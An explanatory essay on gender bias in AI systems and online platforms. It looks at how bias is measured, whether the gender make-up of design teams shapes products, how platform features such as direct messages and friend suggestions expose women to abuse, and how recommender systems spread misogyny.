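# Gender bias in online platforms and AI systems, and the case for gender-aware regulation

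## What gender bias in technology means and how it is measured

Gender bias in technology is a systematic difference in how an online service or an AI system treats or portrays people according to their gender. It can disadvantage women or men. Researchers have looked for it in job advertisements, credit scores, medical advice, face recognition and search results, and more recently in AI-generated text and images. Most of the measurements come from computer science and many of the terms from discrimination law, and the two fields sometimes use the same word differently.

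Campaigners usually argue that men build most online services and AI systems, that the products therefore meet the needs of women and children poorly and lead to unequal outcomes, and that regulators should act. Data-Pop Alliance's *Who Builds, Who Bears* puts women's share of engineering roles in the United States at 16 percent. Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026), an Australian advocacy report, describes harms that "cascade" from women's exclusion from the design, ownership and governance of AI. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, wants governments and companies to build gender equality into every stage of an AI system's life. It found that only 24 of 138 countries mention gender in their national AI strategies, according to Carmo's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* (2026).

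One of these steps can hold without the others, since a mostly male team could build a product that serves women well, and a balanced team could train a system on records that disadvantage them. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) names four mechanisms behind unequal outcomes: systems learn from records of an unequal past, encode existing stereotypes, present their output as objective, and add that output to the data used to train the next model. None of the four requires a male design team. Evidence of unequal outcomes is therefore not enough to establish that the make-up of the team caused them, or that a rule about gender would remedy them.

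### Discrimination, harm and abuse

Direct discrimination is the simpler of the two legal ideas. The EU directive on equal treatment at work, published on EUR-Lex, defines it as treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another in a comparable situation. A café owner who hires only waitresses discriminates directly against men.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or system appears neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Greece once set a single minimum height for everyone who applied to its police school. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 106/17* (2017) reports the court's judgment that such a rule may unlawfully discriminate against women. According to the American Society of International Law's summary of the ruling, the height rule put far more women than men at a disadvantage. A state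 can still defend such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as a police force that can do its job.

Software can work like the height rule. *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* (Smith and Rustagi, 2021), an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a hiring platform called Gild that ranked programmers partly by how much time they spent sharing and developing code online. Women do more unpaid care work and have less time for this, and some use male identities online to avoid harassment. The system ranked women lower, although the measure did not refer to sex.

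Computer scientists tend to classify gender bias by the kind of harm it causes. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the now standard distinction between allocative and representational harm to Barocas and colleagues, who drew it in 2017. Allocative harm comes from being denied a resource or opportunity. The usual example is Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, which the company scrapped in 2018. *Gendered Harms and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Vijeyarasa, 2023) recounts that the tool learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and marked down those that contained the word "women's". Representational harm comes from being stereotyped, demeaned or left out in what a system shows or says, as when an image search for "doctor" returns mostly men.

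Scholars disagree about whether representational or allocative harm matters more. Vijeyarasa cites researchers at UN Women who worry less about certain kinds of representational harm than about the institutions that deny women access and resources. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) argues that stereotypes often contribute to allocative harm and can also do damage themselves. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language software, lists four papers whose techniques address allocative harm and more than fifty that address stereotyping. At least up to 2020, then, researchers knew far more about the associations inside these systems than about who lost a job or a loan because of them.

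Technology-facilitated gender-based violence is abuse that is carried out or worsened with digital tools and that targets people because of their gender or disproportionately affects one gender. One example is a man tracking his former partner's movements through her phone. An expert group convened by UN Women in November 2022 proposed a broad definition that covers physical, sexual, psychological, social, political and economic harm. The group used the term "violence against women" to match existing surveys, but noted that "gender-based violence" could be used instead.

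People also disagree over whether statutes should name sex, gender or neither. Vijeyarasa argues that "neutral" drafting has tended to leave women out of the law, but it has the advantage of covering male and non-binary victims on the same terms as women.

### What the systems do

A platform is a service, such as Facebook or YouTube, where users post material for others and the operator decides the features, default settings and rules. Its recommender system chooses and ranks what each user sees in a feed, typically by predicting what they will click on or watch. A separate automated step, called ad delivery, decides which users in an advertiser's chosen audience see an advertisement. An advertisement aimed at all adults in a city can therefore be shown mostly to men.

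A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. It learns which words tend to appear together, including pairings nobody chose to teach it. UN Women gives the example of Beyza Doğuç, an artist who asked such a system for a story about a doctor and a nurse and got a male doctor and a female nurse. Image generators learn similarly from pictures and their captions, and make new pictures from written descriptions. Many can also alter a user's photograph.

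### Outcome, bias, intent and harm

In a 2015 experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Google showed an advertisement for high-paying executive coaching to men nearly six times as often as to women. Headlines about "sexist algorithms" followed. Laxton and Castro (2015), writing in Real Clear Technology, objected that the skew had many possible explanations, none of which required a sexist algorithm. They argued that the software reflected how people already behave and that society was what needed to be fixed.

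Their objection is sound on intent, since nobody showed that Google or the advertiser meant to keep women away. It is weaker on bias. When the researchers changed the gender setting on user profiles, the advertisements changed, so the advertising system as a whole, including the advertisers' choices and the traces of past users' behaviour, treated people differently by gender. That is gender bias on the definition above, whatever its cause. The experiment did not establish harm, because it did not track whether women who missed the advertisement lost better jobs as a result.

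Indirect discrimination does not depend on intent, so regulators can act on a skewed result alone. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had shown advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The institute held that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights called Facebook's treatment of job advertisements indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

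An unequal outcome also may not settle whether a system is biased. In 2019 a married couple compared their Apple Card spending limits and found that the husband's was 20 times the wife's. Smith and Rustagi treat the case as a sign of bias, but one couple's limits cannot show whether the lender's system treats women differently from men with the same finances.

Harm can also occur without any bias in the system. A location-sharing feature that works identically for everyone can still help a stalker. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Machine Learning* adds that people can use a system unjustly even after it passes a statistical test of fairness. For language models, *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes what a system does, such as producing a stereotype, from the effect this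 has in the world. Most tests of language models measure only the behaviour.

### How researchers measure it

Abuse is measured mainly through surveys of victims. A good survey draws a representative sample, so that researchers can estimate how common the abuse is, who is most at risk and whether it is growing. Comparing surveys is much harder. UN Women Australia lists a rate of 60 percent for women internet users in the Arab States, and 23 percent for women aged 18 to 55 in eight countries, including Denmark, Poland and the United States. These figures don't show that abuse is nearly three times as common in the Arab States, because the surveys covered different groups of women, and answers depend on which acts the interviewer names and whether the question covers a year or a lifetime. National figures range from 16 to 58 percent for similar reasons.

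Globally comparable data on technology-facilitated violence against women are still lacking, according to UN Women's *Tracking Countries' Efforts on Technology-Facilitated Violence against Women and Girls* (2025). Innovations for Poverty Action (2026), a research organization, has collected 19 validated questionnaires, which indicates that people have done a lot of work but that little of it matches. UN Women, WHO and UNFPA's *Technology-facilitated Violence against Women* (2025) sets out a plan, running to 2028, for a common statistical framework. The three UN agencies warn that survey measures are still at an early stage, could underestimate the problem and are hard to keep up to date with new forms of abuse. The framework was still under development in March 2026, according to UN Women's *Progress towards a statistical framework for measuring technology-facilitated violence against women*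 (2026).

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Carmo reports that nearly one in four respondents in a UN Women survey had experienced AI-assisted online violence, but the respondents were women human rights defenders, activists and journalists, whose public work exposes them more than most. A survey that includes only women can show that many women suffer abuse, but not that they suffer more of it than men.

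Counting content does not depend on people's memory or willingness to report. Stanford University (2025) and Walsh describe a very large count published in *Nature* in October 2025. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan examined 1.4 million online images and videos, along with nine large language models, and found that women appear younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories, although women on average outlive men. The sample is too large for a few badly chosen examples to explain the pattern. But a count of online content does not measure how many people see it or how it affects them.

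Counts of reported cases need more caution. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre linked more than 200 allegations of gender-based harm to 11 technology companies between 2014 and 2024, 57 of them to Meta. A company's count depends on how many users it has and how closely journalists watch it, so it is a poor guide to which company is worst. Counts of sexual deepfakes are also limited, because they include only those that searchers find.

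Paired tests give the clearest evidence about a system itself. The researcher submits the same case twice and changes only the person's gender. The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes a test in which GPT-4 ranked likely diagnoses for a patient whose shortness of breath came from a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. The model ranked panic or anxiety disorder higher when the patient was a woman. If only gender differs and the pattern holds over many repetitions, gender must have caused the change. The test doesn't show whether a doctor would follow the ranking, and its result covers only one model, released in 2023.

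A system may show no bias in a paired test and still treat women and men differently in practice. It may ignore the gender label but react to something associated with gender, such as height, attendance at a women's college or a career gap. Vijeyarasa raises this objection to hiring software that hides applicants' names and gender to remove bias.

Researchers can audit a system that is already in use, as those at Carnegie Mellon did with Google's advertisements. The Gender Shades project audited commercial face-analysis systems and, according to Smith and Rustagi, found error rates of 35 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. An average for all women would have hidden much of that gap. This is the case for intersectional testing, which accounts for how gender combines with race, age and other traits. Outside auditors can see a system's outputs but can rarely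 tell why it produces them, and the company may change the system soon after the audit.

Where records exist, researchers can also compare a system's scores with what later happened. According to the Gender Equity Policy Institute, a large US online lender's pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified. In studies of two criminal-justice tools, women were less likely to be rearrested than men with the same risk score. Because this method checks scores against real outcomes, it addresses the objection that a system merely mirrors reality. But the records can be incomplete or misleading, since a lender has no repayment history for people it turned away, and rearrest figures depend on where the police look as well as on who offends.

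### The 133 systems

The most widely repeated number in this field comes from a study with inadequate sampling. Carmo's June 2026 article for UN News cites a study that found gender bias in 44 percent of 133 AI systems, without naming or dating it. The Vic Womens Trust took the figure from UN News for its own 2026 report. Donzel (2026) had already called the study "recent" in March, in *44% of AIs contain gender bias*.

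The figure dates from the spring of 2021. UN Women's June 2024 explainer attributes it to the Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley, where Smith and Rustagi worked. Their 2021 article reports an analysis of "around 133 biased systems" from 1988 onward. Of these, 59 showed gender bias, and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. By 2024, UN Women had dropped the word "biased" and was referring to "133 AI systems across different industries".

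The 44 percent is the share of known bias cases that involved gender, not the share of all AI systems that have a gender bias. *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, the public tracker behind this work from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership, gathers examples of "documented bias" and invites readers to send in more, so it lists only systems that somebody had already reported as biased. If the Berkeley team had added 100 more cases of purely racial bias, the figure would have fallen to about 25 percent without any system treating women better.

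Donzel's version is even less accurate, saying that 44 percent of the sample exhibited sexist stereotypes. Smith and Rustagi found stereotyping in only 28.2 percent of the gender-biased systems. Far more gave women and non-binary people worse service or an unfair share of opportunities.

The real proportion of AI systems with gender bias could be higher or lower than 44 percent. To estimate it, researchers would have to run the same test on a random sample of systems. The Berkeley list was not meant for that, and the 2021 analysis predates ChatGPT and the image generators now in common use.

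## Whether the people who build a product shape whom it serves

The campaigners start from the premise that most people who build AI systems are men, which is correct. The size of that majority depends on which jobs count as building.

In 2026 LinkedIn analysed about 15,000 companies in 27 countries and found that women held 27 percent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 percent of AI roles elsewhere (Carrier Management, 2026). An "AI company" is one where at least a tenth of all jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to Cox, writing in The Persistent. Women held 13 percent of executive AI roles at AI companies.

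New hires are no more balanced by gender. Women made up 26 percent of people hired into US AI roles in 2025, compared with half in other occupations, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). They made up 18 percent of those hired as a "member of technical staff", a common title for people who research and build models at AI laboratories. Data annotators, who label examples for training, were split about evenly between women and men. Median listed pay was $223,000 for members of technical staff and $51,000 for data annotators.

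The Vic Womens Trust puts men at 88 percent of leading AI researchers, which is the best-known figure but an old one. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation, lists the matching 12 percent for women as an "earlier estimate" from UNESCO. It also gives a firmer and more recent figure: women earned 51 of the 295 AI research doctorates that US universities awarded in 2024, or 17.3 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures women's share of AI paper authors and patent inventors. It reports about 30 percent for Canada and Australia, two of the countries with higher shares, and finds no meaningful progress anywhere since 2010. LinkedIn profiles are slightly more encouraging, with women's share of AI talent worldwide rising from roughly 26 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2022.

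Funding figures vary even more. US companies with at least one woman founder raised a record $73.6 billion of venture capital in 2025, or 27.7 percent of the total, according to a Business Wire release from PitchBook, which tracks such deals. More than $30 billion of that went to Anthropic and Scale AI, and Fortune (2026) points out that the total would not be a record without them. Excluding both companies lowers the share to about 18 percent. Scale AI counts because Lucy Guo co-founded it, although she left in 2018, as WLRN (2026) notes. Companies founded only by women received 2.1 percent, according to Finney's *PitchBook · All-female founding teams · 2009 vs 2026*. PitchBook can therefore be cited for women receiving either 2 percent or 28 percent of venture capital, depending on whether the figure covers companies founded only by women or all those with at least one woman founder.

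Women make up 54 percent of design staff and 39 percent of product managers in European technology companies, according to Euronews (2026). The design figure fits poorly with the argument that products serve women badly because men build them. But these jobs rarely lead to executive posts, and the women in them often have little influence over what the company builds. Who makes those decisions matters more to the argument than who has the job title of designer.

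### How a team's make-up could affect its product

The usual explanation is that designers picture users like themselves and try the product on early users, who also tend to be like them. They judge the product by how those users respond, then keep and fund whatever grows. This process doesn't require anyone to dislike women, and a company can interrupt it at any step, for example by recruiting different testers.

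Evidence that a product's builders shape whom it serves consists mostly of individual cases. *Squashing inclusivity bugs in open source software* describes a general pattern in which software tools often support their developers' own way of solving problems. Magenya and V. (2026), in *Why gender diversity matters in technology*, retell a famous example from 1983, when NASA engineers asked the astronaut Sally Ride whether 100 tampons would be enough for a six-day flight. The example shows that highly trained engineers could be badly wrong about an ordinary part of women's lives, but not how often such mistakes happen or how many reach a finished product.

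For *Moving toward a gender equitable internet*, Google researchers interviewed and surveyed nearly 4,000 people in seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. They found that online services tend to assume "one device, one user", while many women share a phone with their family. One woman in Kanpur, India, would watch a video she considered slightly improper and then search for five or six others, so that the next person to use the phone could not guess from the recommendations what she had seen. The team behind Neighbourly, a Google app for local questions and answers in India, added privacy features in response to the research, such as showing only a user's first name.

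The faulty assumption was as much about households as about gender, and a woman engineer in California with her own phone could easily have made it too. Google discovered the problem by asking users, which a team of any makeup could have done.

### Women inventors and women's health

Medicine offers much better evidence that inventors' own lives influence what they invent. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021, *Science*) analysed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 through 2010, a total of 441,504 according to Koning's article for HealthyWomen. They used the National Library of Medicine's indexing software to classify each patent as female-focused, male-focused or neutral. Patents from all-female teams were 35 percent more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health.

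The 35 percent difference is relative, and the absolute difference is smaller. An earlier version of the study, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), reports that the share of biomedical patents focused on women rose from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 percent over the decades. On that base, 35 percent more is three to five percentage points, so most patents by all-female teams would still not focus on women.

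Women's choice of field explains part of the result, since a gynaecologist of either sex will mostly invent for women. But IESE Insight's *Patently underrepresented* reports that the pattern also held within narrow areas of invention such as eye surgery, where women still found opportunities to invent for women. McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that women were also more likely to check whether an invention affects the sexes differently, for example whether a drug has worse side effects in women. Men were less likely than women to focus on men's health as well. Some of the effect may therefore come from women paying more attention to sex differences in general.

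Koning and colleagues estimate that thousands of inventions for women have gone unmade since 1976, partly because too few inventors were women. The estimate depends on the assumption that the inventors' gender caused the difference in what they invented. But inventors were not assigned to teams at random, and a company that already wanted a product for women may have hired women to develop it.

Applying the result to software is also risky. Bodies differ by sex in ways that matter directly to medicine, and the 2019 version includes the caveat that "we would not make this argument for innovation as a whole". The argument probably applies to a period tracker, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a spreadsheet.

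### Nine men in ten

Digital products provide better evidence for the later steps of the chain. In *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments*, Cao, Koning and Nanda (2021) studied 5,742 start-ups that launched between October 2016 and October 2018 on Product Hunt, a website where people from the technology industry try new products and vote on them. About nine in ten Product Hunt users were men.

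The researchers estimated whom each product was for by scoring how closely the words in its launch description are associated with "she", "woman" and "female" as opposed to "he", "man" and "male". An app that helps pregnant passengers ask for a seat scored near the female end of the scale, and a bib for catching beard clippings scored near the male end. They classed the quarter of products closest to the female end as female-focused and the quarter closest to the male end as male-focused. Then they compared estimated visits to each product's own website in the six months before launch and the year after it.

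Before launch, the female-focused products were growing about as fast as the others. In the year after launch, they grew 45 percent less and were five percentage points less likely to have any active users. Male-focused products did as well as neutral ones, so the slower growth cannot be explained simply by a product for one sex giving up half its possible customers.

The gap could still have come from something other than the male audience, such as the site's voting system. An ideal experiment would change the mix of visitors at random, and Product Hunt's daily email newsletter came close to doing this. The newsletter mostly covered products from earlier days. When it featured one aimed at women, more women visited the site, and they also saw that day's new products. Founders could not have planned for this because the newsletter went out after 7 a.m. Pacific time, when the start-ups in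 the sample had already launched.

On days when the newsletter was more female-oriented, the gap in website visits shrank towards zero. On a logarithmic scale, the gap was 0.88 with the most male-oriented newsletter, and switching to the most female-oriented one reduced it by 1.28 (standard error 0.37). Women cast more votes for female-focused products on those days, while men's votes did not increase.

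A product's launch-day audience can matter a year later, partly because early users tell their friends and partly because founders and investors treat the launch as a test. If 90 of the first 100 users are men, the founder of a product for women can ignore their reactions, but then has only ten women to learn from, too few to convince an investor. Start-ups with female-focused products were later less likely to raise venture capital, and their founders seem to have put less work into them. Previous activity on Product Hunt did not protect founders from the effect.

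These results strongly support the idea that unrepresentative early users hold back products for women, but they are weaker evidence that the design team is to blame. Among all-male teams the gap was 50 percent, about the same as in the full sample, and women founders had no special advantage with products for women. (Teams with at least one woman did grow 38 percent less after launch, but this penalty applied whatever the product.) The study covers a single website, and the researchers could not see whether founders changed their products to please men.

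### Inspecting software as Abi and Tim

A team can also correct for its own habits without changing who is on it. GenderMag, short for Gender-Inclusiveness Magnifier, is an inspection method from Oregon State University for finding features that suit some users' ways of working less well than others'. It had spread to 72 countries by January 2026, according to the GenderMag website.

The inspectors go through a task in the software one step at a time while imagining a particular user. Two imaginary users, usually called Abi and Tim, differ in five ways: why they use technology, how they take in information, their confidence with computers, their attitude to risk, and how they learn new software. Abi wants to get a job done, reads everything before acting, doubts her computer skills, avoids risk and prefers step-by-step instructions. Tim enjoys technology for its own sake, acts on the first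 promising piece of information and likes to tinker. On average, Abi's traits are more common among women and Tim's among men, but plenty of men work like Abi.

*GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women* (Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues, 2024) describes an inspection at Google, where engineers check each other's code in an internal tool called Critique. Its Suggest Edit feature lets a reviewer change a colleague's code and send the change as a proposal, instead of explaining it in a comment. To use it, the reviewer had to open the file on a separate page and click a small pencil icon beside the file name.

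The inspectors spent about three and a half hours on this feature. As Abi, they looked in the manual and read "Click on the pencil button", but there was no pencil on the main page. Even if Abi found the editor, she might worry that pressing its "Save" button would permanently change her colleague's code. Tim would eventually find the pencil by clicking around, but he could lose track of the review along the way.

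They recorded 22 problems linked to the five traits, 16 of them while taking the role of Abi. The team fixed six of the problems. It put a labelled button where reviewers were already working, added a help page and changed "Save" to "Save suggestion".

Murphy-Hill and colleagues then compared usage records for 21,109 employees who started on the old version with those for 31,646 who started on the new one. In the old version, women were 18 percent less likely than men to discover the feature at any given point. In the new version, the gap disappeared, and both women and men were 2.4 times as likely to discover the feature as men using the old version.

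The original gap was fairly small. By their thousandth comment, an estimated 62 percent of women and 65 percent of men had found the old feature. The redesign raised both figures above 80 percent, so men gained almost as much as women. That makes it easier to persuade a company to use the method, since it does not have to inconvenience one group to help another.

It's less certain that the gender-specific part of the method was necessary. An ordinary usability inspection might also have found a hidden button, and the researchers did not run one for comparison. They also could not show the two versions to randomly chosen employees at the same time, so something else that changed between the two periods, such as the pandemic, may have contributed to the result. Still, this evidence is much stronger than what existed before. Oregon State researchers had carried out nearly all the earlier evaluations.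 The most direct of these tested a search engine on 20 people, where women failed twice as often as men before the redesign and no more often than men afterwards. Another found that a redesign helped users in general but found no difference by gender.

### Cost, revenue and prejudice

Products can also serve women badly for reasons that don't depend on who builds them, such as ordinary engineering trade-offs that a team of women would also face. The Google inspection is an unusually well-documented example. The team looked for problems that affect women more, found 22 and left 16 unfixed. Some fixes were too difficult for their limited benefit. Others applied only to rare situations, would have confused a different group of users or would have disrupted other parts of the tool.

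The effect of growth targets is harder to separate from the designer-as-user explanation, because the two work together on Product Hunt. The site's mostly male audience makes products for women look unpromising, so founders and investors who back whatever grows drop them. The skewed audience would do less damage without growth targets, and the targets would do women no particular harm if the audience were representative.

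Advertising is the explanation with the least direct evidence here. A service that sells advertising earns more when people use it more, so male and female managers alike have a reason to keep a popular feature even if it exposes some women to abuse. But advertisers also want to reach women, which gives the company a reason not to drive them away. Neither the patent study nor the Product Hunt study measured advertising revenue. A proper test would compare similar teams at companies with different sources of revenue.

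Prejudice in the wider society could be behind all of this. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, argue that AI enters a labour market that already undervalues women's work, and that existing values determine which jobs people consider worth automating. Unpaid care, for example, attracts too little investment for AI to support it. A gender-balanced design team would still have to work with investors and training data from the same society. Google's researchers met women who could not get online because they lacked free time or their family's permission, which are barriers that app designers did not create.

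I would not treat this as a complete alternative, though.

 

Seo and Chung write that men in high-income countries make most of the decisions about what to build. The Product Hunt newsletter changed how well products for women did from one day to the next, while society's attitudes stayed the same.

### Hiring more women

Hiring more women may change a company's products even if the company changes nothing else, but much depends on what the women are allowed to decide. According to AFP, majority-female teams in the patent data were 18 percent more likely to focus on women's health, about half the figure for all-female teams. The 2019 version of the study found a difference of 19 percent for teams with any women and 26 percent for teams led by a woman.

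Koning and colleagues attribute this to control over the research agenda. Scientists rarely choose their topics freely, and a woman who joins an established team may spend years on questions that men picked. Koning and colleagues compare this with research on women managers, some of whom promote other women while others judge them just as male colleagues do. The same explanation would fit Europe's many women designers who have little say over the product.

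Staffing still has some effect despite incentives. Men and women who filed medical patents in the same field and year worked under the same patent law and sold to the same health system, but their inventions still differed. The increase in inventions for women did not appear to slow work on men's conditions.

The Product Hunt findings suggest a limit to what hiring women can achieve. A woman may be more likely to propose a product for women, but if the company tests it on an audience that is nine-tenths male, it will probably look like a failure whoever proposed it. None of these studies randomly assigned women to product teams, so the size of either effect inside a large technology company is unknown. Changing the testers is cheaper and faster than changing the workforce. Google advises product teams to count active users separately by gender and look for a gap, which costs even less.

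## How platform features expose women to abuse

If a platform lets strangers message anyone, new clients can reach a wedding photographer, but a harasser can also reach any woman whose name he knows. How much a feature helps abusers depends largely on its default setting, which applies until the user changes it.

### The UK design study

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a study of such features in 2022 and published it in 2025. *Platform Design and the Risk of Online Violence Against Women and Girls* draws on more than 100 sources and on interviews with 16 civil society organisations, ten platforms and six other experts. The researchers listed 57 features found on eight large services, including Instagram, TikTok and Tinder. They gave each feature one score from 1 to 3 for how many of the services had it and another for how much risk it posed. Their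 final shortlist of 12 features includes location settings, direct messages, screenshots, recommendations, blocking and reporting.

The risk score reflected how often interviewees raised a feature and how dangerous they thought it was. Charities that support victims know a lot about how abusers operate, so the shortlist is a good guide to abusers' methods. But it can't reliably show how much abuse each feature causes, because nobody compared women who used a feature with women who didn't. The shortlist may also be out of date, since the research ended in March 2023 and platforms change their features often.

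Many of the interviewees' complaints were about a lack of friction, the designers' term for anything that slows a user down, such as a confirmation screen. Friction hinders abusers, but it also annoys other users, so companies that want people to use a product more have a reason to remove it. None of the eight services had a policy aimed directly at online violence against women, and they relied instead on general rules, such as those on hate speech.

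DSIT gives rates of abuse for women and girls, and sometimes for children of both sexes, but not for men, so its figures can't show which features harm women more than men.

### Messages, profiles and new accounts

When a platform lets anyone message anyone by default, an abuser can privately send threats or sexual pictures to a woman he has no connection with. DSIT cites a survey in which 30 percent of girls had received unwanted sexual messages or videos through direct messaging. Disappearing messages make it harder for a victim to collect evidence, although some women prefer them for their own private pictures. Tinder shows recipients the prompt "Does this bother you?" when its software detects harmful language, and it also prompts senders to reconsider. DSIT presents these prompts as good examples but has no figures on whether they reduced abuse.

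Public profiles and location settings help people find each other, on dating apps for example, but they can also help abusers find women. One large platform showed users' locations worldwide unless they chose to hide them. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, warned that women in small, remote communities are especially easy to locate. Several interviewees wanted platforms to make the most private settings the default, since many users never change their settings. In a consultation by the World Wide Web Foundation, fewer than half of young women had set their privacy to high. But a private account is of little use to women who are politicians or journalists, because they need strangers to be able to find them.

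Some services ask new users for very little information, so a man who has been blocked by a woman can easily return under another name. The marriage app Muzz makes this harder. It requires a phone number and a live selfie, and its staff compare the selfie with the profile photo before other users can see the profile. The phone check stops a banned user from returning on the same number, though presumably not on a new one.

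Identity checks can also hurt people they are supposed to protect. Among young LGBTQ+ women and girls, 40 percent reported feeling safer with an anonymous account. Refugees, sex workers and transgender people may have good reasons not to give a dating app their documents.

### Sharing, pile-ons and reports

Sharing buttons spread abuse to many more people than its author could reach alone. In the 24 hours after the US Election Day in 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, recorded a 4,600 percent rise in mentions of "Your body, my choice" and "Get back in the kitchen" on X. One post by the far-right activist Nick Fuentes drew nearly 100 million views, according to PBS News Hour. The percentage is so high partly because the phrases had been rare. The count also includes posts that repeated the phrases to condemn them, though these still showed them to new readers.

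Tech and Social Cohesion's *Misogyny by Design* (2026) notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has encouraged platforms to slow users down before they share abusive posts, but only in voluntary guidance. Slowing down sharing does not prevent screenshots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology heard that some abusers repost a woman's content on the anniversary of an earlier attack. Charities considered anti-screenshot technology ineffective, and victims need screenshots as evidence.

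In a pile-on, many accounts attack one person at once. Most safety tools are designed for a single offender, so the victim may have to block accounts and report messages one by one, even if she receives thousands a day. Attackers also move between services. In a study of young women in South India, 31 percent of those who had experienced online sexual harassment said it had happened across several platforms.

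In 2022 Google's Jigsaw unit worked with charities on Harassment Manager, which helped Twitter users sort and export abusive comments and mute or block the people who posted them. The tool saves a journalist some work, but she still has to do the rest herself after the attack. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, Brazil's Decree 12,976 has instead required platforms, since July 2026, to look for signs of coordinated harassment and take proportionate steps to limit the reach of harmful posts, even if the victim hasn't complained. The decree is too new for there to be much evidence of its effects.

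Platforms usually tell victims to report abuse, but in a global survey cited by DSIT, only one in four women who had experienced abuse did so. Many victims expect nothing to happen. In one UK study, 84 percent of women who reported online abuse thought the platform had not dealt with their complaint properly, rising to 94 percent among Black women and women from ethnic minorities. Some of those complaints may have concerned posts that were unpleasant but within the rules, though a woman who gets an automated reply without reasons can't tell whether hers was one of them.

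Blocking is quicker than reporting, so users do it more often. But it leaves the offender's account in place and gives the platform less evidence of what happened.

### An abusability test of friend suggestions

An abusability test examines how someone could misuse a feature to harass, stalk or exploit another person. Ordinary user testing rarely reveals such misuse because the testers try to use the product as its designers intended.

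Many services suggest people a user may know. Refuge told DSIT's researchers that this feature can show an abuser his former partner's profile because they have friends in common, even if she has changed her name. The following example uses invented people and numbers to show how a company might test for this risk.

The team first describes two invented users, Priya and Daniel. Priya has left Daniel, blocked him and opened a new account under another name. Daniel still has her phone number and shares 12 friends with her. He is patient but has no special technical skills. DSIT's researchers also invented typical users, but they built them around women and girls facing abuse, and an abusability test needs to include the abuser as well.

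The team next decides that the feature fails if Priya's new account appears among Daniel's first 100 suggestions within a week. Testers playing Daniel open an account, upload his contacts and add several of the mutual friends. They do this with 20 pairs of test accounts, and Daniel finds Priya in 14 of them. In nine of those cases the software matched her phone number to his contacts, and in five it relied on the mutual friends.

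The first fix is to use a phone number only if both people have saved each other's. Priya has deleted Daniel's number, so this prevents the nine matches. The second is to leave new users out of suggestions unless they opt in, which prevents the other five.

Both fixes also block some wanted contact, which the team measures with 20 pairs of old school friends who would like to find each other. Before the fixes, 17 pairs succeed. After the first fix 15 do, and after both only six do. The team might therefore apply the first fix to everyone and ask new users whether they want the second, with neither answer preselected.

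The fixes also need testing for misuse. If Daniel searches for Priya's number and sees "This person has turned off suggestions", he learns that she has an account, so the service should show him nothing. After launch, the company can count how often women and men each block someone within a day of seeing them as a suggestion. It should repeat the misuse test whenever it changes the recommendation software. These measures would not stop a mutual friend from tagging Priya in a photograph.

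### How misogyny reaches people who did not look for it

A recommender system can spread misogyny even if no one designed it to. For each video it could show next, the system typically estimates how likely the user is to finish, like, comment on or share it. It combines these estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring videos.

Suppose a finished video is worth one point and a comment is worth five. A cooking video has a 40 percent chance of being finished and a 1 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. A rant about women has a 35 percent chance of being finished and a 6 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. The rant ranks higher although fewer people would finish it, and it would rank higher even if every comment were angry. Real systems use many more signals, but any system that rewards reactions regardless of their kind has this problem.

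The software bases its estimates on what similar users did. If many people who watch gym videos also watch clips that blame women for men's troubles, it may offer those clips to a teenager who only wanted to get stronger. If he watches one out of curiosity, it may offer him more. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that even mild material from the "manosphere", a loose set of online communities hostile to feminism, can be an entry point to more extreme views.

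Researchers can use test accounts to pose as new users, scroll through a platform's feed and record what appears. A Dublin City University team did this on TikTok and YouTube Shorts, where misogynistic or male-supremacist content appeared within 23 minutes on average, according to HOPE not hate, a British anti-extremism group. Wilson (2024), in *Online misogyny driven by people making money 'hand over fist'*, reported that the platforms were "bombarding" young men with such messages.

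The audit is good evidence that the software delivers this material quickly, but weaker evidence that real young men see a lot of it, because a test account has no friends or history and the researchers decide what it watches. The result also depends on what the researchers count as misogynistic, and the feeds may have changed since 2024.

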